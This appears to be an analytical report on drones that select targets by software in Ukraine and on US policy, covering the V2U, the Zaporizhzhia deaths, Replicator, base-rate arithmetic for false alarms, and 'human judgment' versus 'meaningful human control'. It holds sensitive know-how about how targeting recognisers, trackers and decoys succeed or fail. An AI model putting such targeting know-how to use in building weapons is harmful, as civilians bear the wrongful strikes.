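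The institute also found that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale. One Ukrainian developer called the technology "raw". It usually worked on fixed-wing drones, but crews struggled to get small quadcopters close enough to lock on, and the drones had trouble following moving targets. Both armies had turned to fibre-optic drones instead. A newer Russian drone, the Tyuvik, was just entering mass production, and its developers said it struck targets that operators had chosen.

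The biggest change since then is the number of drones. If CSIS is right about the Molniya, Russia launched more than 2,000 drones with machine vision in a single month, three months after the assessment. Tracking also seems to have improved. Kateryna Stepanenko, a Russia researcher at the institute, said in early 2026 that the operator still had to determine the target but that drones were "increasingly able to pursue" it afterwards, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. Merlin Hipp, whose German company has collected data from ZALA's loitering munitions, thought their AI was "getting better and better", though he develops drone AI himself and stands to benefit if the subject sounds urgent.

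Recognition has improved more slowly. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly failed to spot targets that sharp-eyed pilots could see, even though engineers had trained the software on plenty of footage of Russian tanks in fields. Russia has also painted its aircraft differently and put tyres on them, which may confuse software trained on pictures of unaltered aircraft.

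Tracking is easier because a person identifies the target at the start, and the software only has to find the same object a fraction of a second later, when it has hardly changed. The institute's judgement still seems right for the Russian drones in wide use, except the V2U, which reportedly selects its own targets.

### American loitering munitions and Replicator

The closest American equivalent to the Lancet is the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition that AeroVironment makes for attacks on armoured vehicles. The company says that an operator picks the target on a tablet screen, that the weapon tracks and attacks it, and that the operator can call off the attack and try again.

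The Pentagon bought the Switchblade 600 for Replicator, which Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced on 28 August 2023. Replicator aimed to field "multiple thousands" of inexpensive uncrewed systems within two years, to offset China's greater numbers of ships and missiles. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), the Pentagon has confirmed only a few of the systems, including Anduril's Altius-600, a drone that can serve as a loitering munition.

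Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that officials insisted humans would always be in control. But a Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon for use.

Replicator delivered less than it promised by its deadline. AeroVironment had begun supplying Switchblades by December 2024 (Aviation Today, 2025). A former official put the total from all manufacturers by summer 2025 at "hundreds", with thousands more on contract, but the exact number is secret, according to The Washington Times (2025). *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026) puts the cost of the first phase at about $1 billion over two years. Hicks and Sherman helped run the programme and had reason to claim success, but they write that they cannot say whether it met its goal on time.

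The Wall Street Journal reported, according to Responsible Statecraft, that some systems were unreliable and that some existed only as concepts when the Pentagon selected them. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could command large numbers of different drones in an attack.

That software could change who selects the targets. If marking one target takes an operator 20 seconds, marking 100 takes more than half an hour. The Pentagon could add operators, or let software assign the drones to a discrete group of targets that a person has approved, and the weapons would remain semi-autonomous. If the software also found the targets and attacked without a person's approval, the weapons would no longer be semi-autonomous. The Pentagon has chosen seven companies to work on Replicator's autonomy and command software, but it has not explained publicly how targeting will work.

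The Pentagon told The Washington Times that Replicator has since moved to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, part of Special Operations Command. The group focuses on larger attack drones, while a programme called Drone Dominance covers smaller ones, according to the Royal Australian Air Force's *‘It’s alive’: Biden-era Replicator drone initiative lives on as DAWG*. A separate task force took over Replicator's second phase, which buys defences against drones.

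On 30 September 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. A four-star officer will lead the command, the first new one of its kind since Space Command in 2019, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The command does not exist yet. It needs legislation and has a target date of 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026) in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. Until then, a team called Project Agincourt will test ways for combat units to work directly with manufacturers. The plans Vincent describes cover procurement, organisation and careers, but not who will select targets.

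The Pentagon is also developing target recognition. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. KJZZ does not name the projects or say whether a person must approve the targets.

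| Weapon | Who selects the target | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lancet | A person | CSIS, combat film and Ukrainian intelligence |
| Molniya, mass-produced versions | A person | CSIS |
| Tyuvik | A person | Its developers' description |
| Switchblade 600 | A person | Its manufacturer's description |
| Altius-600 | Not established | The Pentagon has confirmed only its selection |
| Undisclosed Replicator weapons | Unknown | Classified |

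### When the drone hits something else

The Institute for the Study of War reported that footage published in January 2024 showed a Lancet lock on to an armoured vehicle, swerve at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A tracker that switched to a better match would produce this result, but a mechanical fault or pilot error could too.

The Pentagon's directive treats such a jump as a failure and the drone as still semi-autonomous, even though nobody decided to attack the debris. That is reasonable if jumps are rare, because a soldier whose bullet ricochets has still chosen a target, but it is less convincing if they are common. Suppose the tracker jumps in 1 attack in 100 over open fields but in 1 in 4 on a crowded street. An officer who knows this and orders an attack on the street leaves part of the target selection to the software, even though the drone is the same. The manufacturers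 do not seem to have published such rates for any of these weapons.

While the link works, the operator can see the tracking mark move off the target and steer the drone away. The tracker is meant for when the link fails, but then nobody can correct it. The software could abort the attack whenever the match becomes poor, in keeping with the directive. But an armed drone without a link has to come down somewhere, and its owners may prefer a probable hit to losing the drone without hitting anything.

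An attack can also go wrong when the tracker works perfectly, because the situation can change after lock-on in ways that might have changed the human's choice of target. A drone that locks on to a truck from 600 metres away and flies at 30 metres per second takes 20 seconds to arrive. In that time, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 30 metres, enough to leave a nearby house and reach the truck. Soldiers in the truck may also climb out and surrender.

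An artillery shell can take longer than that to land, and nobody can call it back, but the gunners know roughly where it will fall. A tracker will follow a truck from an empty road into a market, so the people at risk may be different from those the operator saw. Designers could make the mark expire after a few seconds, as they could with a pilot's approval for a CCA to fire.

The human's choice is most in doubt when the software loses the target altogether. If the truck drives behind a barn, a simple tracker may wait briefly for the same patch of image to reappear and then stop tracking. A drone that can recognise trucks could search for any truck instead. If two come out from behind the barn, the software has to pick one, and it may pick one that the operator never saw. Better recognition would prevent mistakes like the debris pile but also let the drone find a replacement target. An army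 could argue that the drone was only meant to find the original truck again, but to an observer its behaviour would look much like that of a drone sent to attack any truck it found.

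## Drones that choose their own targets

Russia has reportedly used two drones in Ukraine that don't need a person to mark a target: the V2U, a loitering munition, and a new version of the Molniya. By contrast, a drone that searches for a truck it has lost track of still needs a person to mark the truck first. A Ukrainian manufacturer says Ukraine has also tested drones that choose their own targets. Ukrainian specialists have taken apart captured examples of the Russian drones, so the hardware is fairly well known, but it is much harder to establish what the software did in a particular attack.

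### The V2U

Ukraine's military intelligence agency, GUR, first noticed the V2U at a public event in Kazan, Russia, in September 2024, and the drone's first known use in combat was in February 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). The manufacturer is unknown. Much of the public information about the V2U comes from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert known as "Flash" who examines captured drones and now advises President Volodymyr Zelensky. He estimated that by mid-May 2025 Russia was launching as many as 30 to 50 a day.

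GUR announced in June 2025 that the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. It can also navigate without satellites, apparently by comparing the ground below with stored pictures. But early examples also had a mobile-phone modem that let an operator fly the drone manually.

CSIS reports that the V2Us Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 carried these modems, while those it recovered in October and November had no external link. The change may have begun by September, when, according to Telegraf's *Угроза будущего* (2026), Beskrestnov wrote that he had come across a third V2U without a modem.

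The missing modem is good evidence that nobody could steer or stop these drones after launch, but not that they selected their own targets, because a missile that flies to fixed coordinates does not need a link either. The evidence for target selection is what else Ukrainian investigators report: a camera, a computer powerful enough to run image recognition, the software on it, and the way the drones behaved. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone, which seems about right. The V2U's use in combat reaches the fourth grade of evidence, but its target selection does not, because outsiders have only descriptions of the software and cannot run it.

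### What the software recognises

CSIS says the V2U reportedly uses a trained object detector, which draws boxes around parts of a picture and gives each box a class, such as "truck", and a score between 0 and 1. A second program can then steer the drone towards any box with a class on the target list and a score above a set threshold.

But CSIS also writes that the V2U recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". Taken literally, the two descriptions conflict. A trained detector assigns a class to everything it finds, and an ordinary one processes one image at a time, so it doesn't use motion.

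CSIS may only mean that the network matches visual patterns and has no information about what a truck is for, which is true of every such network. The V2U may instead use a detector to find a vehicle and then a simple tracker, like the Molniya's, to follow it by contrast and movement. Or the developers may have trained the detector on one broad class, such as "vehicle", so that it can't distinguish an army truck from a delivery van.

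The danger to people on the ground depends on which explanation is right. A drone that has a separate class for army trucks will attack a bus only by mistake, but one that attacks anything that moves and stands out from the background will treat any passing bus as a target. Anyone with the recovered software could probably settle this by reading the list of classes.

### Seven drones over Velykyi Burluk

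The best-known V2U attack was in Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region, in May 2025. Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a nearby market, formed a circle and dived. CSIS adds that the drones had left their planned mission to do this. Long War Journal traces the story to Beskrestnov alone and gives no casualty figures, and Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* calls it an "attempted strike".

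A witness can see seven drones circle and dive, but investigators would need the original mission plan, perhaps from a recovered computer, to know that the drones left it. CSIS does not explain how anyone obtained that plan. An operator may also have seen the market on video in May and chosen it, since V2Us still had modems in June and July.

Beskrestnov's later remarks seem to conflict with his earlier report that drones had chosen a market as their target. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that Russia started to enable AI control in the V2U in 2026, a year after that report. The discrepancy may come from a loose paraphrase.

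If the software did choose the targets, it may have mistaken civilian vehicles for military ones. Long War Journal also suggests that the developers may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles, because Ukrainian soldiers often drive them.

### Painted wings and swarm claims

The drones' coordination is even less certain than their choice of target. Photographs show V2U wings in different colours, and Beskrestnov thinks the drones use the colours to recognise one another. CSIS builds on this idea, saying that each drone's camera identifies its neighbours by their markings, so six or seven can keep formation without radio. It says that if air defences shoot one down, the others take evasive action and regroup.

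CSIS says the role of the markings is an inference. Long War Journal points out that the drones could have communicated through their modems or by Wi-Fi, and that GUR did not address swarming. Launch crews could also have painted the wings to tell the drones apart on the ground. A circle does not prove that the drones were communicating, because seven drones with the same instruction to circle the same point will form one anyway.

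Better evidence would be a class for wing markings in the recovered software, or a recording of drones regrouping after a loss while nearby receivers picked up no radio traffic. But either would show only that the drones adjust to one another. A swarm also divides up tasks, and nothing in the Velykyi Burluk account shows the seven drones dividing up targets.

Less evidence supports other Russian claims about swarms. Kronshtadt, a maker of large drones, has promoted swarms since 2021. Its concept uses an uncrewed jet called Grom to direct up to ten small drones, which can exchange tasks and replace a lost leader. In 2023 the company announced a partnership to develop swarm-control software, but at a 2024 arms show it displayed only an updated Grom airframe. CSIS found no public evidence that anyone had fielded such a swarm, and the Ukrainian soldiers it interviewed could not confirm one. CSIS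 argues that observers would probably have seen a working swarm by now, because Russia readily sends unfinished weapons to the front.

Reports about Ukrainian swarms are more specific. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* describes drones that run software from the company Swarmer. A reconnaissance drone maps the route, and the bomber drones communicate with each other to decide the order of attack. Swarmer says humans approve the strikes. Early missions overloaded the network, and an invented success story would probably leave out that failure.

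### The Zaporizhzhia attack

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, failed to get round a nearby building and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, The Insider reported. Kramer (2026) gives the fullest account in his New York Times article, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*.

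According to Kramer's Ukrainian sources, people programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station. Once it was close, its software chose the object to hit, most likely propane tanks, which it was trained to recognise. The drone hit a wall before it reached them.

Investigators who examined drones from this and other attacks on the city found cameras and small commercial Nvidia computers, but no antennas. The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). Its computer was not encrypted, and Ukrainian officials say they could see stored pictures of the terrain and code that showed which kinds of object the drone would attack. The code is stronger evidence that the drone chose its own target than the missing antennas are, because a drone that only flies to coordinates has little use for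 a list of target classes.

However, the account comes from Ukrainian officers, experts and investigators, and Ukraine has an interest in showing that Russia uses such weapons on civilians. The Times published pictures of computers from two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed only that the pictures showed its product. It is also unclear which drone the code came from. Kramer links it to the attack itself, while The Insider mentions computers from the wreckage of other drones. Outsiders can't check the code because Ukraine has not published it.

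The software's choice was also narrower than Kramer's title suggests. An operator who picks one petrol station has arguably selected the target, and software that finds the propane tanks only decides which part of it to hit. That would make the drone semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. But if the station was only a place to start searching, the software selected the target. The drone was an autonomous weapon if it would have flown on and attacked tanks in another yard after finding none at the station.

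The three people died because the drone failed to avoid a building, not because of a recognition error. A missile on a fixed course could have hit the same wall. Russian planners, not software, had chosen to attack a petrol station in a city. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been testing autonomous drones on pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, and on military recruitment centres.

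### Whether these were the first such deaths

Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) widened the claim to the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. That broader claim can't be right, because Russian mines, which explode without anyone approving each explosion, have killed Ukrainian civilians.

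Bondar's claim is easier to defend, but earlier reports seem to conflict with it. CSIS itself wrote in April 2026 that Russia kept using the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties". Telegraf quotes Beskrestnov as saying in September 2025 that the drone had already attacked crowds at a market. Gwara Media reports that V2Us attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026, two months before the deaths in Zaporizhzhia.

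None of these reports names anyone who died or gives a death toll, and "casualties" can mean wounded people. The Zaporizhzhia case therefore seems to be the first with both named victims and a detailed technical account of the drones, but it may not be the first in which someone died. If the V2Us killed anyone in Velykyi Burluk and their software chose the market, those deaths came more than a year earlier.

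It is also unclear how common such attacks have become. tportal's *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju* reports that in June 2026 Beskrestnov said both sides were still in the early stages of testing machine target selection in combat. Kurs' *Russia serially uses AI drones, Ukraine lags in scaling* reports that by September he was saying Russia used AI drones "serially" while Ukraine had only prototypes. Both statements can be true if the September one was mainly about drones that navigate and recognise objects, and if few of those select their own targets.

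In August 2026, a Russian commander said that Russian drones near Lyman were finding Ukrainian soldiers by their uniforms, according to RT's *Командир Балу* (2026). RT is Russian state media, and the claim is only an announcement. If it is true, it is worrying even when the drones recognise uniforms perfectly, because wounded or surrendering soldiers still wear them.

### Ukraine's ten quadcopters

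In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, claimed that Ukraine had run a test two years earlier in which it sent out drones to destroy anything in a given area. New Scientist published his claim in *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026).

Channel 24's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* reports that ten quadcopters flew to an area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator" mode and began searching for targets. They had no link to an operator and sent back no video. Piloted drones later inspected the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

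Nobody saw the ten drones attack, and no footage from before or after has been published. This was an active part of the front, so artillery or other drones could have killed the soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), he is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones and wants Ukraine to relax the rule that a human must take part in the last step.

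Even if his account is accurate, it doesn't show how well the software chose targets. UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* notes that nobody knows how the drones compared with human pilots. An instruction to attack everything in an area makes recognition easier, because the software doesn't have to tell soldiers from civilians. The people who chose the area have to be sure that no civilians or friendly troops are in it.

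| | Velykyi Burluk | Zaporizhzhia | Ukrainian test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2025 | July 2026 | About 2024 |
| What people chose | A mission, details unknown | One petrol station | An area |
| What the software reportedly chose | Vehicles and people at a market | Probably propane tanks | Anything it found |
| Main evidence | One expert's report | Hardware and code, as Ukrainian officials describe them | The manufacturer's account |
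| Reported deaths | No figures | Three civilians | "A couple" of soldiers |

Kokhanovskyy described the clearest case of an autonomous weapon, but his evidence for it is the weakest. Ukrainian officials have much better evidence from Zaporizhzhia, but it concerns a drone whose operators had already chosen the site.

Ukraine says it does not use such weapons routinely. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, of a Ukrainian drone regiment, told reporters that his unit's drones lock on to targets and steer themselves over the last few metres, but don't select targets without an operator. But according to Meduza, Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said that Ukraine was testing drones in Crimea that do select their own targets. There are no reports of deaths from those tests.

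### American weapons

There is no public record of an American drone choosing a person or vehicle by itself and attacking it in combat. In current American practice, AI may detect, identify or rank targets, but a human makes the final decision to attack, according to Small Wars Journal. The journal also says that AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war did not go as far as what Kokhanovskyy described.

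An older American weapon comes fairly close. In 2003 the US Air Force dropped Sensor Fuzed Weapons on a column of Iraqi vehicles. Each bomb scatters small warheads that search the ground with heat sensors and fire when they detect a vehicle. The warheads selected which vehicles to hit, but the aircrew had chosen the column, so under the Pentagon's directive this would probably count as an attack on a specific target group.

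American forces may have used drones that choose their own targets, even though no case is public. Many American programmes are secret, and a drone without a link leaves no operator's log or video. But American forces have had less need for such weapons than Russia or Ukraine, because they have rarely fought under such heavy jamming.

### Why recognisers make mistakes

Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the Zaporizhzhia drone was trained in virtual reality, so real scenes may have differed from its training data. Simulated pictures are easy to make and always correctly labelled, but simulated propane tanks may lack the rust, shadows and parked cars found on and around real ones. Calibre Defence adds that computer vision can be unreliable where fighting has changed the terrain.

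CSIS considers changing conditions a central problem for battlefield AI. Developers can retrain the software on new pictures, and Kronshtadt sells a system that lets drone units do this with images from their own aircraft. But a drone that explodes and has no radio link returns no pictures. Calibre Defence makes the same point about Beskrestnov's theory that the Russians were training the V2U's software in combat. A reconnaissance version of the V2U, which lands by parachute, could supply the pictures needed for training.

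An image of a vehicle sometimes doesn't show whether it is a military target. Armoured vehicles and howitzers look distinctive, but both armies also drive ordinary cars and vans. A van full of soldiers looks the same from above as a van full of parcels. A human pilot might wait to see who gets out, but recognition software that examines only the van can't distinguish the two.

Decoys exploit the same weakness. If the software attacks anything shaped like a rocket launcher, the enemy can build a wooden one. Decoys fool people too, but a person may notice that there are no wheel tracks behind the launcher and that nobody has come near it all day. Once an enemy learns what the software responds to, one decoy design may fool every drone that uses it.

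UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* quotes a Ukrainian expert who worries about errors that build up before a drone starts searching for a target. If something goes wrong while the drone flies 200 kilometres on its own, it may endanger friendly troops or civilians.

### Rare targets among many vehicles

Even a drone with an accurate recogniser makes many wrong attacks if real targets are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an area has 100 civilian vehicles for every military one, and that the recogniser detects 95 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly labels 1 per cent of the civilian ones as military. If it examines 100 military and 10,000 civilian vehicles, it raises 95 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so about half of its alarms are wrong.

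In general:

share of alarms that are wrong = *f* × *c* / (*f* × *c* + *d*)

where *d* is the share of military vehicles it detects, *f* is the share of civilian vehicles that set off a false alarm, and *c* is the number of civilian vehicles for each military one. The same recogniser performs very differently in different places:

| Civilian vehicles per military vehicle | Correct alarms per 100 military vehicles | False alarms | Share of alarms that are wrong |
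|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 95 | 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 95 | 100 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 95 | 1,000 | 91% |

A manufacturer could truthfully advertise "95 per cent detection and 1 per cent false alarms" for a drone that chooses its own targets, both on a supply road near the front and in a city. When the drone identifies a vehicle as military, it is almost always right on the road, where half the vehicles are military, but usually wrong in the city, where very few are.

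Detecting more real targets hardly reduces the share of alarms that are wrong. Even if the recogniser detected every military vehicle, half of its alarms would still be wrong where civilian vehicles outnumber military ones 100 to 1. To reduce wrong alarms to 5 per cent of the total, the developers would have to lower the false-alarm rate to 0.05 per cent, or one civilian vehicle in 2,000. They can raise the score required for an attack, but the drone then misses more real targets. If this cut the detection rate to 60 per cent and the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent, about 14 per cent of alarms would be wrong.

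The example assumes that the recogniser judges each vehicle once. A drone's camera may take 30 pictures of the same van in a second. If each picture had an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in that second would be 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26 per cent. In practice, consecutive pictures are similar and have similar errors, but designers still have a reason to require an alarm to persist over many pictures before the drone attacks.

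A person who checks every alarm can catch many false ones before they do harm, although supervisors also make mistakes. An autonomous weapon attacks on every alarm without this check.

Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* argues that Russia can accept algorithms with an error rate of 25 per cent because it can launch so many cheap weapons. This makes sense for missed targets, since another drone may find them, but launching more drones also increases the number of attacks on the wrong objects. If a quarter of the drones hit something civilian, launching 1,000 would result in 250 such hits.

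### Could such weapons spare civilians?

Kramer reports that some experts think armies should be required to put AI in their weapons, because a drone with target-recognition software can check its target before it strikes, while a shell or unguided bomb cannot. The argument has some merit. Gunners may need dozens of shells to hit one truck in a village, and the shells that miss can hit houses. A drone might need only one small warhead, and its software could break off the attack if a bus pulled up beside the truck.

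The software will break off an attack to spare a bus only if its developers have trained it to recognise buses and programmed it to do so. Ukrainian accounts of the code from Zaporizhzhia mention objects to attack, but none to avoid. Greater precision doesn't protect civilians if the people who launch the drone send it to a petrol station in a city.

The argument also depends on what the new weapon replaces. An autonomous drone may well be safer than a barrage of shells, but in Ukraine it often replaces a drone whose pilot can watch the target and call off the strike. A commander may also use it alongside artillery rather than instead of it.

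A small change in the false-alarm rate can determine whether a drone does less harm than shelling. If there are 100 civilian vehicles for each military one, the invented recogniser, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, attacks about 105 civilian vehicles for every 100 military ones. If each wrong attack kills 1.5 people on average, that is about 1.6 civilian deaths per military vehicle, not counting bystanders. The drone therefore does less harm than shelling if shelling the same area would kill two civilians for each military vehicle destroyed. At a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, the drone's figure rises to about 3.2 and it does more harm. Nobody has published the real false-alarm rate of any of these drones.

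To test the claim properly, researchers would need to compare how many civilians autonomous drones, piloted drones and artillery kill for each military target they destroy, in places with similar numbers of civilians. They would have to include drones that crash on the way, as the one in Zaporizhzhia did, and attacks that the software breaks off.

Trials before use could measure the false-alarm rate, but the published scenario for a recent Ukrainian trial of drones with automatic guidance included no civilian vehicles or decoys. The scenario therefore tested whether a drone could hit a target, not whether it would leave other vehicles alone. Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* reports that each drone had to lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it in at least two of three attempts. Six of seven manufacturers passed, but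 with so few attempts, a drone that hits half the time has an even chance of passing.

Combat records will be hard to collect because these drones transmit no data back to their operators. But some land without exploding, and an investigator who recovers a working computer from one could run its target-recognition software on thousands of pictures of ordinary traffic and count the false alarms. Ukraine says it has already read the code on at least one of these computers, so it may be able to publish a false-alarm rate.

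## What the rules say about human control

No treaty limits how often an autonomous weapon may attack the wrong object. The rules that governments have written or are discussing are mostly about the people who use the weapon, and there are two competing standards for their role. The Pentagon's directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many governments and campaigners want "meaningful human control", which would probably rule out some weapons that the American standard allows.

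### Judgment and control

The American standard means roughly that someone who understands the weapon decides where, when and against what to use it. It can't mean that a person approves each attack, because it applies to autonomous as well as semi-autonomous weapons. How much judgment is "appropriate" has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

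"Meaningful human control" has no agreed definition either. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* describes weapons as lacking it when people delegate life-and-death decisions to machines. Supporters of such control generally want users to be able to foresee what a weapon will attack, and to limit or stop it. *Autonomous weapons* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), also uses the phrase but makes more specific proposals. It calls for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and would restrict the rest to "military objectives by nature". An autonomous weapon could then attack a tank, which is military by nature wherever it is, but not a civilian van, which becomes a military objective only while soldiers use it.

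A hypothetical mission shows how a weapon can meet the American standard and still lack meaningful human control. A commander believes enemy tanks are hiding in 100 square kilometres of woods and farmland. He sends drones to search the area for an hour and attack any tank they recognise. Jamming has blocked radio links, so nobody can watch the drones or call them back. Senior officials have approved the weapon, and a lawyer has checked the plan. In tests, the weapon mistook 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles for tanks. The latest reports suggest the residents have left.

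The commander has used his judgment in choosing the area, the time and the class of target, and he knew how the drones behave. But he doesn't know which objects they will attack, and if the residents return on tractors ten minutes after launch, nobody can stop an attack on them. Most supporters of meaningful human control would reject the mission for that reason.

The commander could reduce the danger without restoring the link:

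expected wrong attacks = *f* × *n* × *A* × *t*

Here *f* is the false-alarm rate, *n* is the number of civilian vehicles the drones examine per square kilometre each hour, *A* is the area and *t* is the time in hours. If *n* is 5, the drones examine 500 civilian vehicles during the mission, and the expected number of wrong attacks is 0.5. If the commander limits the drones to 4 square kilometres and 15 minutes, they examine 5 vehicles, and the expected number falls to 0.005.

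Both missions use the same software. Some supporters of meaningful human control might accept the smaller mission, since the commander can check 4 square kilometres just before launch and less can change in 15 minutes. Others would reject both because they want a person to be able to stop every attack. People can therefore also disagree about what "meaningful" requires, but the disagreement is at least about what people can know and do after launch.

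The UN experts' draft tried to satisfy both camps by requiring "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to Al-Monitor (2026).

### American policy in 2026

The Pentagon applies its standard through reviews. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior civilian officials and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before troops receive them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews when the military need is urgent. The procedure is stricter than anything Russia has made public, but it is departmental policy, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress.

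In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days to account for AI's rapid progress, NDTV reported. The deadline passed in September with no new text, and none seems to have appeared by early December. By then officials were already setting deadlines for the new Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

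Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads Special Operations Command, gave some idea of how the standard might develop. He told a conference that he could see a future in which AI determines which targets to hit, but that people must be confident it will deliver violence only where they intend, according to AP. Under this version of human judgment, a person's main job would be to decide whether to trust the weapon.

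The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April also anticipates less human control. The Pentagon did not publish it, but Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's article. The doctrine's new chapter on the future predicts that AI will initiate actions while humans monitor, which would leave humans out of the loop if they couldn't stop an attack in time. The chapter also says that fast wars and enemies' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

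The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That can be true of current practice, since the doctrine describes a possible future. The doctrine also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply any. It leaves them to other documents, most obviously the overdue directive.

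The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to define the American standard more precisely. Its draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June, keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would also require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The weapon would have to record how it selected targets and give operators enough data to monitor it.

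The drones hunting tanks would probably fail this test, because nobody could supervise them once they had left. A timer that switches the drone off isn't manual control, though a lawyer might argue that it counts as a way of ending the attack. The committee kept the word "judgment" but gave it much of the meaning of "control".

The same draft, however, largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would write the existing review into law, set up a database of failures and near misses, and forbid the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would also have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that these weapons work against enemies who adapt. That same year, the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

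The committee approved only a draft, and it is unclear whether its human-judgment provisions will reach the final act. In October, the draft's proposal for a robotics command was still only in the Senate's version, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

### What the auditors found

A 2021 Pentagon memo set out six tenets for responsible AI, which mainly concern oversight, verification, real-time monitoring and cooperation with allies. In an October survey of ten military AI projects, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) asked whether developers follow this guidance. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, KJZZ reported, and three did not know whether monitoring would continue after deployment.

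Most of the teams had nonetheless taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said that the tenets were not rules, although the people involved understood them to be important. Some of the ten projects were tools for processing surveillance, not weapons.

Ten projects are also too few to draw much of a conclusion about the more than 300 the Pentagon is building. Even if the GAO had picked them at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about an eighth to three-quarters.

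In 2023 the division that teaches the tenets had permission to hire ten people. By February 2026 it had filled only three of the posts, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the others. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's two recommendations, to deal with the understaffing and to clarify who oversees AI, but had not carried them out by 22 October. Hegseth's priorities may be part of the reason. In January he argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk to national security than "imperfect alignment".

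### Anthropic's contract

Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, tried to limit autonomous weapons by contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. When negotiations failed, Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a designation that lets the Pentagon keep a company's products out of its contracts. He announced the decision four days before the formal determination on 3 March 2026.

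Anthropic gave two reasons for its position on weapons. It thought the technology was not yet reliable enough and that humans should make the final decision to use force. If the software became reliable enough, only the second objection would remain.

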